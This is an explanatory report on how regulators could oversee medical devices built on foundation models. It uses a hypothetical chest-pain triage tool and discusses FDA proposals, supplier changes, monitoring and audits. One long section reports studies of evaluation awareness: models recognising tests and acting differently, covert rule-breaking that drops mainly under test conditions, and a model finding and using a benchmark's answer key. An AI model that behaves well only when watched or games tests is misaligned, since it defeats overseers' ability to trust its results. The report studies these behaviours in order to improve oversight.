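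In one example, Swedish researchers downloaded a language model to find drug side effects in patient records. Its developers had already adapted it to Swedish clinical notes, but it still needed more training and newly labelled records to reach a score of about 0.8 out of 1. Even a model from the right field and language may therefore need a lot of work before it suits a particular task. Microsoft warns customers that its healthcare foundation models are not intended for clinical use as supplied.

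St John Lynch and colleagues offer a checklist, which they compared with the Chinese standard. For most topics, the maker records how much documentation the supplier provides. The topics include the model's version and structure, the amount and quality of its training data, its results on the original task, protection of private data, and resistance to attack. The repeatability entry is particularly useful for the chest-pain tool because it accepts different wording as long as the meaning stays the same. If the supplier provides too little, the researchers recommend that the maker assume the worst case when planning its tests.

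The checklist seems to suit a model that a company downloads and adapts, such as one that classifies X-rays. Some of its questions, such as how many nodes each layer has, would be hard to answer for a commercial chat model, and the answers would reveal little about how that model handles chest pain. Questions about training data and earlier results are more useful. The researchers would like the IEC to publish the checklist as a technical report, which would be guidance, not a requirement.

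They also polled 44 people at a Boston conference on medical device cybersecurity in October 2025. Thirty percent reported using pre-trained models in product development, 61% did not, and 9% were unsure. Asked how to classify such a model, 34% chose SOUP, 43% chose "AI component" and 14% chose "integrated software item". The researchers conclude that the industry is unclear about what these models are and how to control them.

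The poll only weakly supports that conclusion. A bought model can be both an AI component and SOUP, so people who chose the first answer weren't necessarily confused. The 44 respondents were all at one specialist conference, and even if they had been a random sample of the industry, the true share using pre-trained models could be anywhere from about 18% to 44%. The researchers treat the poll as an early indicator, and they don't know whether the people who chose SOUP were the ones who used the models.

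### A confidential file for FDA

In its August paper, FDA suggests that suppliers could send information about their models directly to the agency, in what it calls a Foundation Model Device Master File. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of the proposal, explains that a model's developer or a company that provides access to the model could file voluntarily. FDA would keep the contents confidential, but a device maker could refer to the file in its own application with the file owner's permission.

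The file might contain the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its supported uses and its known limitations. It could also include the model's safeguards, the availability of audit logs, a commitment to announce updates, and results on healthcare benchmarks, including those for different patient groups. Several device makers could refer to the same file, so the supplier wouldn't have to answer the same questions for each application.

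FDA already runs a master file programme for devices and a similar one for drugs. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the proposal to the case of a gel capsule manufacturer that doesn't want to reveal its ingredients. The capsule company sends its recipe to FDA and gives a drug company a letter of permission. The drug company includes the letter in its application, and FDA's reviewers read the parts of the recipe that matter for that drug. If they find a problem, they can raise it with the capsule company without revealing the recipe to the drug company.

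FDA does not approve a master file when the agency receives it, and a file on a foundation model would not authorise the model for any medical use. The maker of the chest-pain tool would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective.

Under this arrangement, FDA's reviewers might learn that the model does badly on messages from older women, but the device maker, which has to write the risk file and choose the tests, might not. The reviewers could ask for more tests on older women, but the maker would have to infer the problem from that request. A better file would have two parts, one with the weights and training methods for FDA alone, and one with the known failures for every customer that builds a medical device.

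Model files would also go out of date faster than capsule recipes. US drug regulations require the owner of a master file to notify every company that relies on the file before changing it. A similar duty for model suppliers would fill the row on updates in the SOUP table, but FDA has so far described only a voluntary commitment.

### Changes that the supplier starts

In Question 24, FDA asks how device makers should detect changes that originate with the model's developer and judge their effect on safety. Arnold & Porter describe a range of possible controls, from a note in the device maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be hard to apply here because the developer can change the model before the device maker has requested authorisation. Lenz points out that the quality-system rule requires new verification when a device maker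 changes a design, but a generative AI product may change without a distinct design change. She thinks FDA may need to update the rule.

The maker can reduce the problem by paying for a fixed version of the model, which the supplier promises not to alter. This prevents unexpected changes until the supplier retires that version. FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, the diabetes product with a conversational interface, after receiving its application on 29 September 2025. If the chest-pain tool's supplier gave 60 days' notice and the maker spent 30 of them testing a replacement, an equally quick review would finish 55 days after the old model was retired, and the maker would have to withdraw the tool in the meantime. A contract that kept the old version running for a year would avoid this, but a small customer may not be able to get one.

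The contract can also require the supplier to give notice of changes. Where it applies, ISO 13485 already calls for a written agreement that the supplier will notify the manufacturer before any change that affects whether the product still meets the manufacturer's requirements. But the supplier doesn't know which changes affect advice about chest pain. It might make the model more reassuring for lonely users without seeing any medical significance in the change. The clause should therefore cover any change to the weights, safeguards or serving software, whether or not the supplier thinks it matters. Hall Render also recommends terms on audit rights, incident response and plans for losing the supplier.

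In October 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unexpected change to a cloud supplier's model. Suppose an update raises the chest-pain tool's miss rate to 3%. A nightly test of 100 heart-attack messages would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. But the new model could have been answering patients for almost a day by then. At 5,000 conversations a week, 1% of them involving an emergency, about seven patients with an emergency would have used it. Nightly tests limit how long a bad update stays in use, but only a fixed model version prevents it from reaching patients.

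The maker could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The supplier then couldn't change that copy, and the maker could record the fingerprint of every file. The rows on training data and known faults might be as empty as before, and the maker would have to run the model securely itself.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this because a study before sale covers only one version of the model. Lenz notes that FDA has offered similar trades in the past but has been reluctant to make them in practice. For a rented model, the trade would be safer if the contract also let the maker go back to the previous version, since otherwise monitoring could reveal a problem the maker could not fix quickly.

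### Who should carry the duties

FDA accepted comments on the paper until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Provider groups told FDA that technology companies, not doctors, should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that a tool's maker is best placed to evaluate it. The argument is convincing when the choice is between a doctor and a company, but the chest-pain tool has two companies behind it. Its maker is best placed to test the advice patients receive, and the model's supplier is best placed to know what the model learned from and what has changed.

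The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has model suppliers, device makers and healthcare systems among its members, and they could disagree about who should do this work. In its comments, it asks for requirements that rise gradually with risk, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around them. It also opposes treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it. It would rather consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care, and how urgent the decision is. Both factors would make the chest-pain tool risky, because nobody checks its advice first and a frightened patient may act on it within minutes.

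The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, had earlier commented on FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. St John Lynch and colleagues report that it asked the agency to make clear that developers of foundation models do not have to follow the quality-system regulation. This would fit past practice, since US quality rules have long exempted companies that make only components and left the device maker to control what it buys.

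After FDA's November 2024 meeting on generative AI, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the agency already had enough power over these products, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). In a later consultation on measuring the performance of AI devices, the American Hospital Association argued that existing device rules do not yet fully account for bias, invented answers and gradual changes in performance (*AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*). Device groups again preferred the existing controls (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*).

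The old exemption for components works when the buyer can inspect what it buys. A pump maker can measure every motor and reject the bad ones, but the chest-pain tool's maker cannot inspect a model on somebody else's servers. Applying the whole quality-system regulation to a general-purpose model would be excessive, since most of its customers have nothing to do with medicine. Narrower duties would address most of the problem. Suppliers that accept medical-device customers would keep a list of known failures, identify each version precisely and give notice before changing it. The device maker would remain responsible for everything else.

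A supplier may have little reason to accept even those duties. FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose" in Question 25, which asks how to make a voluntary master file useful. Innolitics thinks suppliers could compete on disclosure, because device makers would choose the model that made FDA review easier. That might persuade a company that specialises in medical models, but a developer with a billion users could find the extra sales too small to justify the work or the risk of revealing something about its training data.

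The European Union's AI Act requires some of this disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them about the model's capabilities and limits, and about the type and origin of its training data. Device makers would still need a fault list and a promise of advance notice. But once a supplier has written the document for European customers, it can give the same document to American ones with little extra work.

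### Cleared devices that use foundation models

It is hard to find out which marketed devices use a foundation model. The clearest case is a triage tool from Aidoc that examines CT scans of the body for 11 urgent problems, including appendicitis and pelvic fractures. FDA cleared the tool on 7 January under the number K252970, and its published record describes a "foundation model-based" system (FDA, 2026). Aidoc adapted a locked foundation model to the task and then locked the result, so the tool does not change in use.

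The same record describes an earlier Aidoc product, K251406, in the same way. That product looks for tears in the aorta, and FDA cleared it in May 2025. But its public summary refers only to a "deep learning algorithm", according to Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), so a search of the summary for "foundation model" would have missed it.

By 1 May 2026, Innolitics had found the phrase in only two FDA summaries, out of more than 1,500 AI devices. The second is for another Aidoc triage tool, K253578, which FDA cleared in February. Innolitics thinks companies often use older, familiar terms to make substantial equivalence easier to show.

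Innolitics counts 14 cleared devices that use or build on foundation models, but that total is too high. For four of them, the FDA summary mentions only a related technique, such as a transformer, a type of neural network that can also serve a single narrow purpose. For another eight, Innolitics relied on press releases, research papers or the range of conditions the product detects. One of those eight, Paige Prostate, runs on a design that Innolitics itself says predates Paige's foundation model. The FDA's records firmly support only three devices, all from Aidoc. The FDA plans to label foundation models in its public data, which should make the next count easier.

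UpDoc is harder to classify. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 what it called the first cleared software device to use large language models that talk to patients. FDA had cleared the product in December 2025 and lists it in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database as a drug-dose calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product, K253281, does not contain the term "language model".

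The two accounts are compatible. FDA's summary describes a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service. A clinician sets each patient's insulin doses, limits and blood-sugar targets, and the software calculates instructions from those settings. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes a similar division in a company patent, where a language model gathers information and a fixed algorithm handles the dose, but a patent doesn't prove what the cleared version contains. It is reasonable to conclude from the company's account that UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, and from FDA's that the model does not choose the dose.

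The language model could still cause harm under this division. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 140 and the Conversation Service records 240, a correct formula could recommend too much insulin. FDA's summary reports that patients and clinicians could use the product safely in usability studies, but gives no error rate for the conversation. It marks non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "not applicable".

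The summary also describes UpDoc's predetermined change control plan, which lets the company adjust default settings, add insulin products and dosing features, translate the app and accept data from new sources. Every change must pass all its tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The summary doesn't list a new or updated language model among these changes, so the public record doesn't show what would happen if a supplier replaced the model the app uses for conversation.

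Neither company offers a full precedent for the chest-pain tool, whose maker would rely on another company's model to judge whether a patient's words describe a heart attack. Aidoc built its own foundation model and can keep it locked, and UpDoc leaves the dose to fixed rules that a clinician has set.

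## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Even a complete and accurate test record can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently with patients.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators faced this problem a decade ago. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. Both models had passed the official laboratory test. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. The cars' software detected the laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

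Volkswagen's laboratory emissions figures were accurate, so an audit of the laboratory's records would have found nothing wrong. US rules already required carmakers to disclose software that weakens emission controls, but Volkswagen hid it. Measuring the same cars in a second setting revealed that their emissions differed from the laboratory results. The US Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, without specifying which tests. The European Union began to require road tests for new models in 2017.

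Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, and specialists later found it in the code. An AI model may learn during training to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it, in which case there is no line of code to find. A regulator can still compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

### How often models recognise a test

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each conversation, such as whether the conversation's purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The conversation's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

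The researchers then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't sort the conversations when asked is unlikely to notice a test unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The results also depend on method. Every model rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most realistic, and which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Using questions chosen for one model could understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

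Models rarely mention being tested unless asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely rare, but says models probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. Tests of scheming are an exception, and Li and colleagues cite an evaluator who saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of such runs.

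Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open-weight models instead. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. For each prompt they recorded the activations, a, which are the numbers a layer of the model passes on to the next. The average difference gave them a direction, v:

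v = (1/16) Σᵢ (aᵢ, user − aᵢ, evaluator)

The position of a new prompt's activations along v gives the prompt a score from test-like to real. At the best layer, this score separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to one benchmark showed no sign that the model recognised a test, and the score hardly predicted which answers would, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. The benchmark questions and users' messages also differed in subject and style, which may account for part of the internal signal. Even so, a reviewer who finds no mention of a test in the chest-pain tool's reasoning can't conclude that the model took the messages for real ones.

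### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. If the chest-pain tool recognised every test but gave patients the same advice as it gave in testing, the test results would still predict its behaviour in use.

Researchers can check whether awareness of a test affects behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal signal for that awareness while the model runs, which they call steering. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem steered the model QwQ, which showed awareness of a test on 17.7% of one set of prompts. Steering lowered the rate to 0.81% or raised it to 57.9%. It also changed how readily models complied with harmful requests.

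In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add a harmless kind of label to its computer code only when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made the model behave during a test as it did with real users. Hua's team could confirm this because they had created the difference themselves, but with an ordinary model nobody has the right answer to compare with.

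In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and less common when they introduced it. Some of the improvement was therefore probably specific to tests.

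By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Similarly, in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model behaved much the same when the environment looked more real. Together, the experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but they do not show how often this happens in unaltered models. Tests for deception are the most vulnerable to this problem, because a deceptive model would have a reason to behave well in them.

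The wording of messages could matter more for the chest-pain tool, which has no obvious reason to treat real patients worse. The AI Security Institute found a 24-percentage-point gap in measured sycophancy between prompts written as questions and prompts written in other forms. If the maker's test messages all ask "Could this be indigestion?", they may not show how the tool replies to a patient who writes "It's only indigestion."

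### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity that covers both causes:

ED = P_T − P_D

P is a behaviour that testers can score, such as missing a heart attack. P_T is its average rate when the surroundings resemble a test, and P_D is its average rate on the same tasks when the surroundings resemble ordinary use. If the chest-pain tool misses 1% of heart attacks in tidy test messages and 3% in patients' own words, the Evaluation Differential for misses is 1 − 3 = −2 percentage points. A model has a separate differential for each behaviour.

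To compare different behaviours, the paper divides ED by the typical spread of the scores:

nED = ED / (σ + ε), where σ = √((σ_T² + σ_D²) / 2)

Here σ_T and σ_D are the standard deviations of the scores in the two settings, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the chest-pain tool, nED is about −0.14. Statisticians would usually call that a very small effect, but it means three times as many missed heart attacks. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, and for rare and severe failures the plain difference is the more useful one.

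They also prove that an average score cannot reveal ED. Suppose one tool never misses a heart attack in test-like messages but misses 2% in realistic ones, while another misses 1% in both. On an equal mix of the two kinds of message, both tools miss 1%. Testing more messages would only make that estimate more precise, so testers have to score the two kinds separately.

What a nonzero differential does to a safety claim depends on the claim. For a claim that a harmful behaviour occurs no more often than a limit τ, the claim fails in ordinary use whenever:

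ED < P_T − τ

If the limit is 2% and the test result is 1%, the right-hand side is −1 percentage point. A differential of −2 points is lower than that, so the tool passes its test but exceeds the limit with patients. The paper sorts claims into four types, applied here to the chest-pain tool.

| Type | Original claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The tool can recognise a heart attack described as a weight on the ribs | The claim stands for the conditions of the test |
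| ED-degraded | The tool misses 1% of heart attacks | It misses 1% in test-like messages, and more in patients' own words |
| ED-inverted | The tool misses no more than 2% | Withdrawn for patients |
| ED-undetermined | Red teamers' tricks fail on ordinary days too | Unknown, because those scenarios exist only as tests |

### TRACE

The paper's procedure for reaching these verdicts is called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). An auditor of the chest-pain tool would first write down the exact claim, the scoring rule, the limit and the model's version. She would then prepare each case twice, once in the style of the original test and once as a patient would write it. People who don't know which version is which try to sort the messages, and she lists the features that helped them, such as symptoms in a neat order. If she can't defend the patient-style versions as realistic,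 the audit stops and the claim is undetermined.

Otherwise, she runs both sets on the same version of the tool and calculates ED with a margin of error. She removes the listed features one at a time to find which ones change the result. In her report, she prints the original claim beside the restricted one and gives the reason for the restriction.

An outsider can do most of this with ordinary customer access, which is a great advantage for a regulator. The realistic set is the weak point because the auditor has to guess what ordinary use looks like, and the model may respond to features that no human sorter noticed.

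Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied TRACE only to published accounts of past incidents, none of which included matched results from realistic conditions. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found and used the answer key. Without a realistic comparison, its score gives no reliable estimate of how well it researches a customer's question.

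### Three additions to the file

Li and colleagues want developers to publish a measure of evaluation awareness beside each safety result. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) records how often models mention unprompted that they may be in a test, and how well they recognise a test when asked. It also separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to sabotage a laboratory's research will look like a test however well the testers disguise it. Messages about heart attacks, however, are normal for a triage tool, so its maker can remove most of the signs that they are part of a test.

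A reviewer can use an awareness rate to judge how much to worry about a result, but not to tell which way the result is wrong. Some evaluators treat a high rate as disqualifying. Heidari and colleagues describe one who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it suspected it was being tested. A developer that receives such a refusal should file it with the test reports.

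Paired tests are more useful for the chest-pain tool because they directly measure how its results differ between tidy test messages and patients' own messages. In this invented example, each of 1,000 heart-attack cases appears in both forms.

| | Patient's message: correct | Patient's message: missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Test message: correct** | 975 | 18 |
| **Test message: missed** | 4 | 3 |

The tool missed 7 test messages and 21 patients' messages, so ED is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to −0.5). If the style made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The result doesn't show whether the tool detected the test or handled the patients' wording less well, but a regulator would restrict the claim in either case.

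The realistic half of a pair is hard to make. Telling the model that the conversation is real may not be enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that writes a marker in test-like settings. A note saying it was in deployment reduced the markers much less than a note saying it was not under evaluation. Some testers take a real conversation, delete the last replies and have the model being tested write new ones. Li and colleagues replaced as many as nine messages this way and found that traces of the original model still affected the scores.

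Arnold & Porter list another option from FDA's August discussion paper, shadow deployment, in which a device runs alongside real care without affecting it. The chest-pain tool could receive the messages patients send to a hospital's nurse line while only the nurse replies. The inputs would be real, but the test would end after the tool's first reply, because the patient would never see its questions. The test therefore couldn't check row C3, the warning the tool drops over a long conversation.

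Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated this activity into text and found signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Anthropic didn't measure whether the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, so a regulator can't use these results to correct a test score. Steering, which alters the internal activity, can also damage a model. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty replies at some settings. Inspection also requires access that most outsiders lack.

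### Complaints, adverse events and recalls

Records from use have a different strength, because they concern real patients. A device maker must keep a file of complaints, recording the product, the date, the details and the company's response. If a woman complains that the chest-pain tool told her husband to rest, the maker should be able to find the conversation in its logs and the tool's version in its configuration records. Field reports can also expose failures that nobody tested for. Within two days of releasing its April 2025 update, OpenAI saw that the model was sycophantic, which its tests had missed.

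A US device maker generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury to FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. FDA publishes the reports, but warns that they can't establish how often an event occurs, because many events go unreported and nobody counts the uses. If a patient dies at home after bad advice from an AI tool, the family may never learn what the tool wrote, so they may not know there is anything to report. In 2025 Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices, and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices could have had few or no reports because they were safe, because few people used them or because people didn't report the problems.

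A recall is firmer evidence because the company has accepted that something needs correcting, though the correction may be only a software update. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues studied recalls of 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, about 6% of the total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that ordinary use quickly revealed faults that the evidence before sale had not. Recalls were concentrated among products without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data.

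That link doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be used on more patients, which would make rare faults more likely to appear. A fault that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably appear soon among 100,000 patients, but only about 5% of the time among 500. If the companies whose devices were used most also published the least validation, missing validation would be correlated with recalls even if validation did nothing to prevent them. Larger companies may also be better at detecting faults and more willing to announce them. And a device can be recalled for a fault unrelated to its AI. The study is a good reason for FDA to ask for clinical validation, but it doesn't show how many recalls validation would prevent.

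### Incident reports for AI models

Developers of foundation models have narrower duties. Under the European code of practice, a company that learns its model was involved in a death should send the AI Office a first report within ten days. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to a person's health and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition covers events such as catastrophic harm or an injury caused by loss of control of a model, so a patient's death after ordinary bad advice would not normally count.

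A supplier may not know about that death, because it sees only a message and a reply, while the device maker hears from the family. The contract between them should require the maker to report confirmed harms to the supplier, and the supplier to tell its other medical customers about them. Otherwise each device maker could discover the same fault only after its own patients have been harmed.

### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

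FDA's August paper describes three monitoring methods that might justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. The maker could periodically repeat the benchmark tests against the original limits, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and software could check for drift, a gradual change in performance. FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision.

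Innolitics, which favours the trade, argues that the cost of a study before sale can bankrupt a small company, and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The consultancy has a stake in the answer because it builds such products for clients and proposed the idea to FDA in 2024. The industry magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association also sees a benefit, believing that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance while maintaining safety.

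FDA has been reluctant to make such trades in the past, and Lenz thinks that monitoring after sale may require new legal powers. FDA's paper leaves that question open. People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that when FDA asked in an earlier consultation how to monitor AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring.

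The chest-pain tool shows a more basic difficulty. Its 5,000 weekly conversations include about 50 emergencies. If it misses 2% of them, one patient a week gets the wrong advice. Each of FDA's three methods could overlook that patient:

- Repeated benchmarks use test messages, so they carry over any gap between tests and real use.
- About 4,500 conversations a week end without ambulance advice. Clinicians who read 100 of those at random would find the missed case about once in 45 weeks, by which time about 45 patients would have had the wrong advice.
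- Drift software would see roughly 499 ambulance recommendations in a week instead of 500, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 20.

A better method would be to find patients whom hospitals later treated for a heart attack and check what result the tool had given them. The maker should arrange the necessary patient consent and hospital cooperation before launch. Relying on evidence gathered after sale makes most sense where failures are frequent enough to count, quick to appear and reversible. Missed heart attacks are rare, hard to detect and often irreversible, so the tool's maker should have to produce most of its evidence before sale.

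### FDA's TEMPO pilot

FDA is already trying a version of the trade with lower-risk products. Its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices is connected to ACCESS, a programme in which Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for older people, pays for managing chronic conditions. Under the terms in FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a US manufacturer may ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements while participants in ACCESS use its device. These can include authorisation before sale and the rules on informed consent and ethics boards in research. The device must support clinician-supervised treatment for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle or joint pain, depression or anxiety, and must not present a potential for serious risk to patients.

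In exchange, manufacturers collect and report data from real use. FDA suggests interim reports, for example every six months, covering adverse events and new risks. It also expects each company to eventually use the data to apply for authorisation. Before choosing a participant, FDA may ask for a plan for reducing risks, performance goals, a statistical plan, and evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *Staying on TEMPO* that FDA had not specified how much evidence a company needs to enter.

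FDA plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas for its TEMPO pilot. On 22 July 2026, it announced the first, Dexcom, for a programme that combines glucose data with AI-generated advice. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

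Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, offers an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. A patient with depression may mention suicide to the agent, so it is not obvious how to distinguish this product from one with a potential for serious risk.

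The pilot could show whether companies report problems promptly and whether their data is good enough to support an application. It will be harder to learn whether the devices work, because FDA's list of useful information doesn't include a comparison group, and patients with chronic conditions often improve or decline for other reasons. The chest-pain tool would be a poor candidate for the pilot, since its main failure could kill someone within hours. Good results from glucose advice would therefore only weakly support releasing an emergency tool on the same terms.

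## Checks by someone other than the developer

The FDA can accept some of a device maker's evidence on trust because it can send inspectors to check the rest. The developer of a foundation model usually writes and stores the safety testing records and decides who may read them.

### Inspectors and notified bodies

An FDA inspector chooses which records to follow. At the company that makes the chest-pain tool, she might start with a complaint from a woman whose husband had a heart attack after the tool told him to rest. She could look up the version he used, find the last change to its instructions, and ask the engineer who approved that change why nobody retested the tool with the heart-attack messages. She can copy records and, before leaving, give the company a written list of the problems she found. A company that refuses to let her in breaks the law. If the company doesn't correct serious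 problems, the FDA can publish a warning letter, seize products or ask a court to stop sales.

In Europe, much of this work is done by notified bodies, private organisations designated by national authorities. They review a manufacturer's technical file, audit its quality system and issue the certificate it needs to sell all but the lowest-risk devices. The manufacturer chooses its notified body and pays the fees. This spares governments the cost of a large inspectorate, but a notified body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

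Such audits missed a fraud at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which for years filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved file. About 300,000 women received PIP implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, and its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, they announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

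The auditors had checked PIP's documents against the rules but not against the implants. Invoices might have been enough to expose the fraud. A hypothetical company that sells 10,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each needs three tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only one tonne of the approved kind, the other implants contain something else. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records unless they had signs of a problem. The EU's 2017 device regulation introduced surprise audits, with product tests, at least once every five years.

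An AI developer's computing records could serve the same purpose as the gel invoices, because training and test runs use chips whether or not anyone reports them.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies safety and security claims and judges the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

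They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company's other systems. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot but run an internal version on the same computers with more permissions and fewer filters. It may also protect the service its customers use while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. An auditor who looked only at the public product would accurately report that it was safe but miss the larger danger.

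The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could conclude | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Replies from several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Standard tests brought out no dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
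| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; computing records; staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
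| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware, and sites at short notice | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the most advanced ones to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

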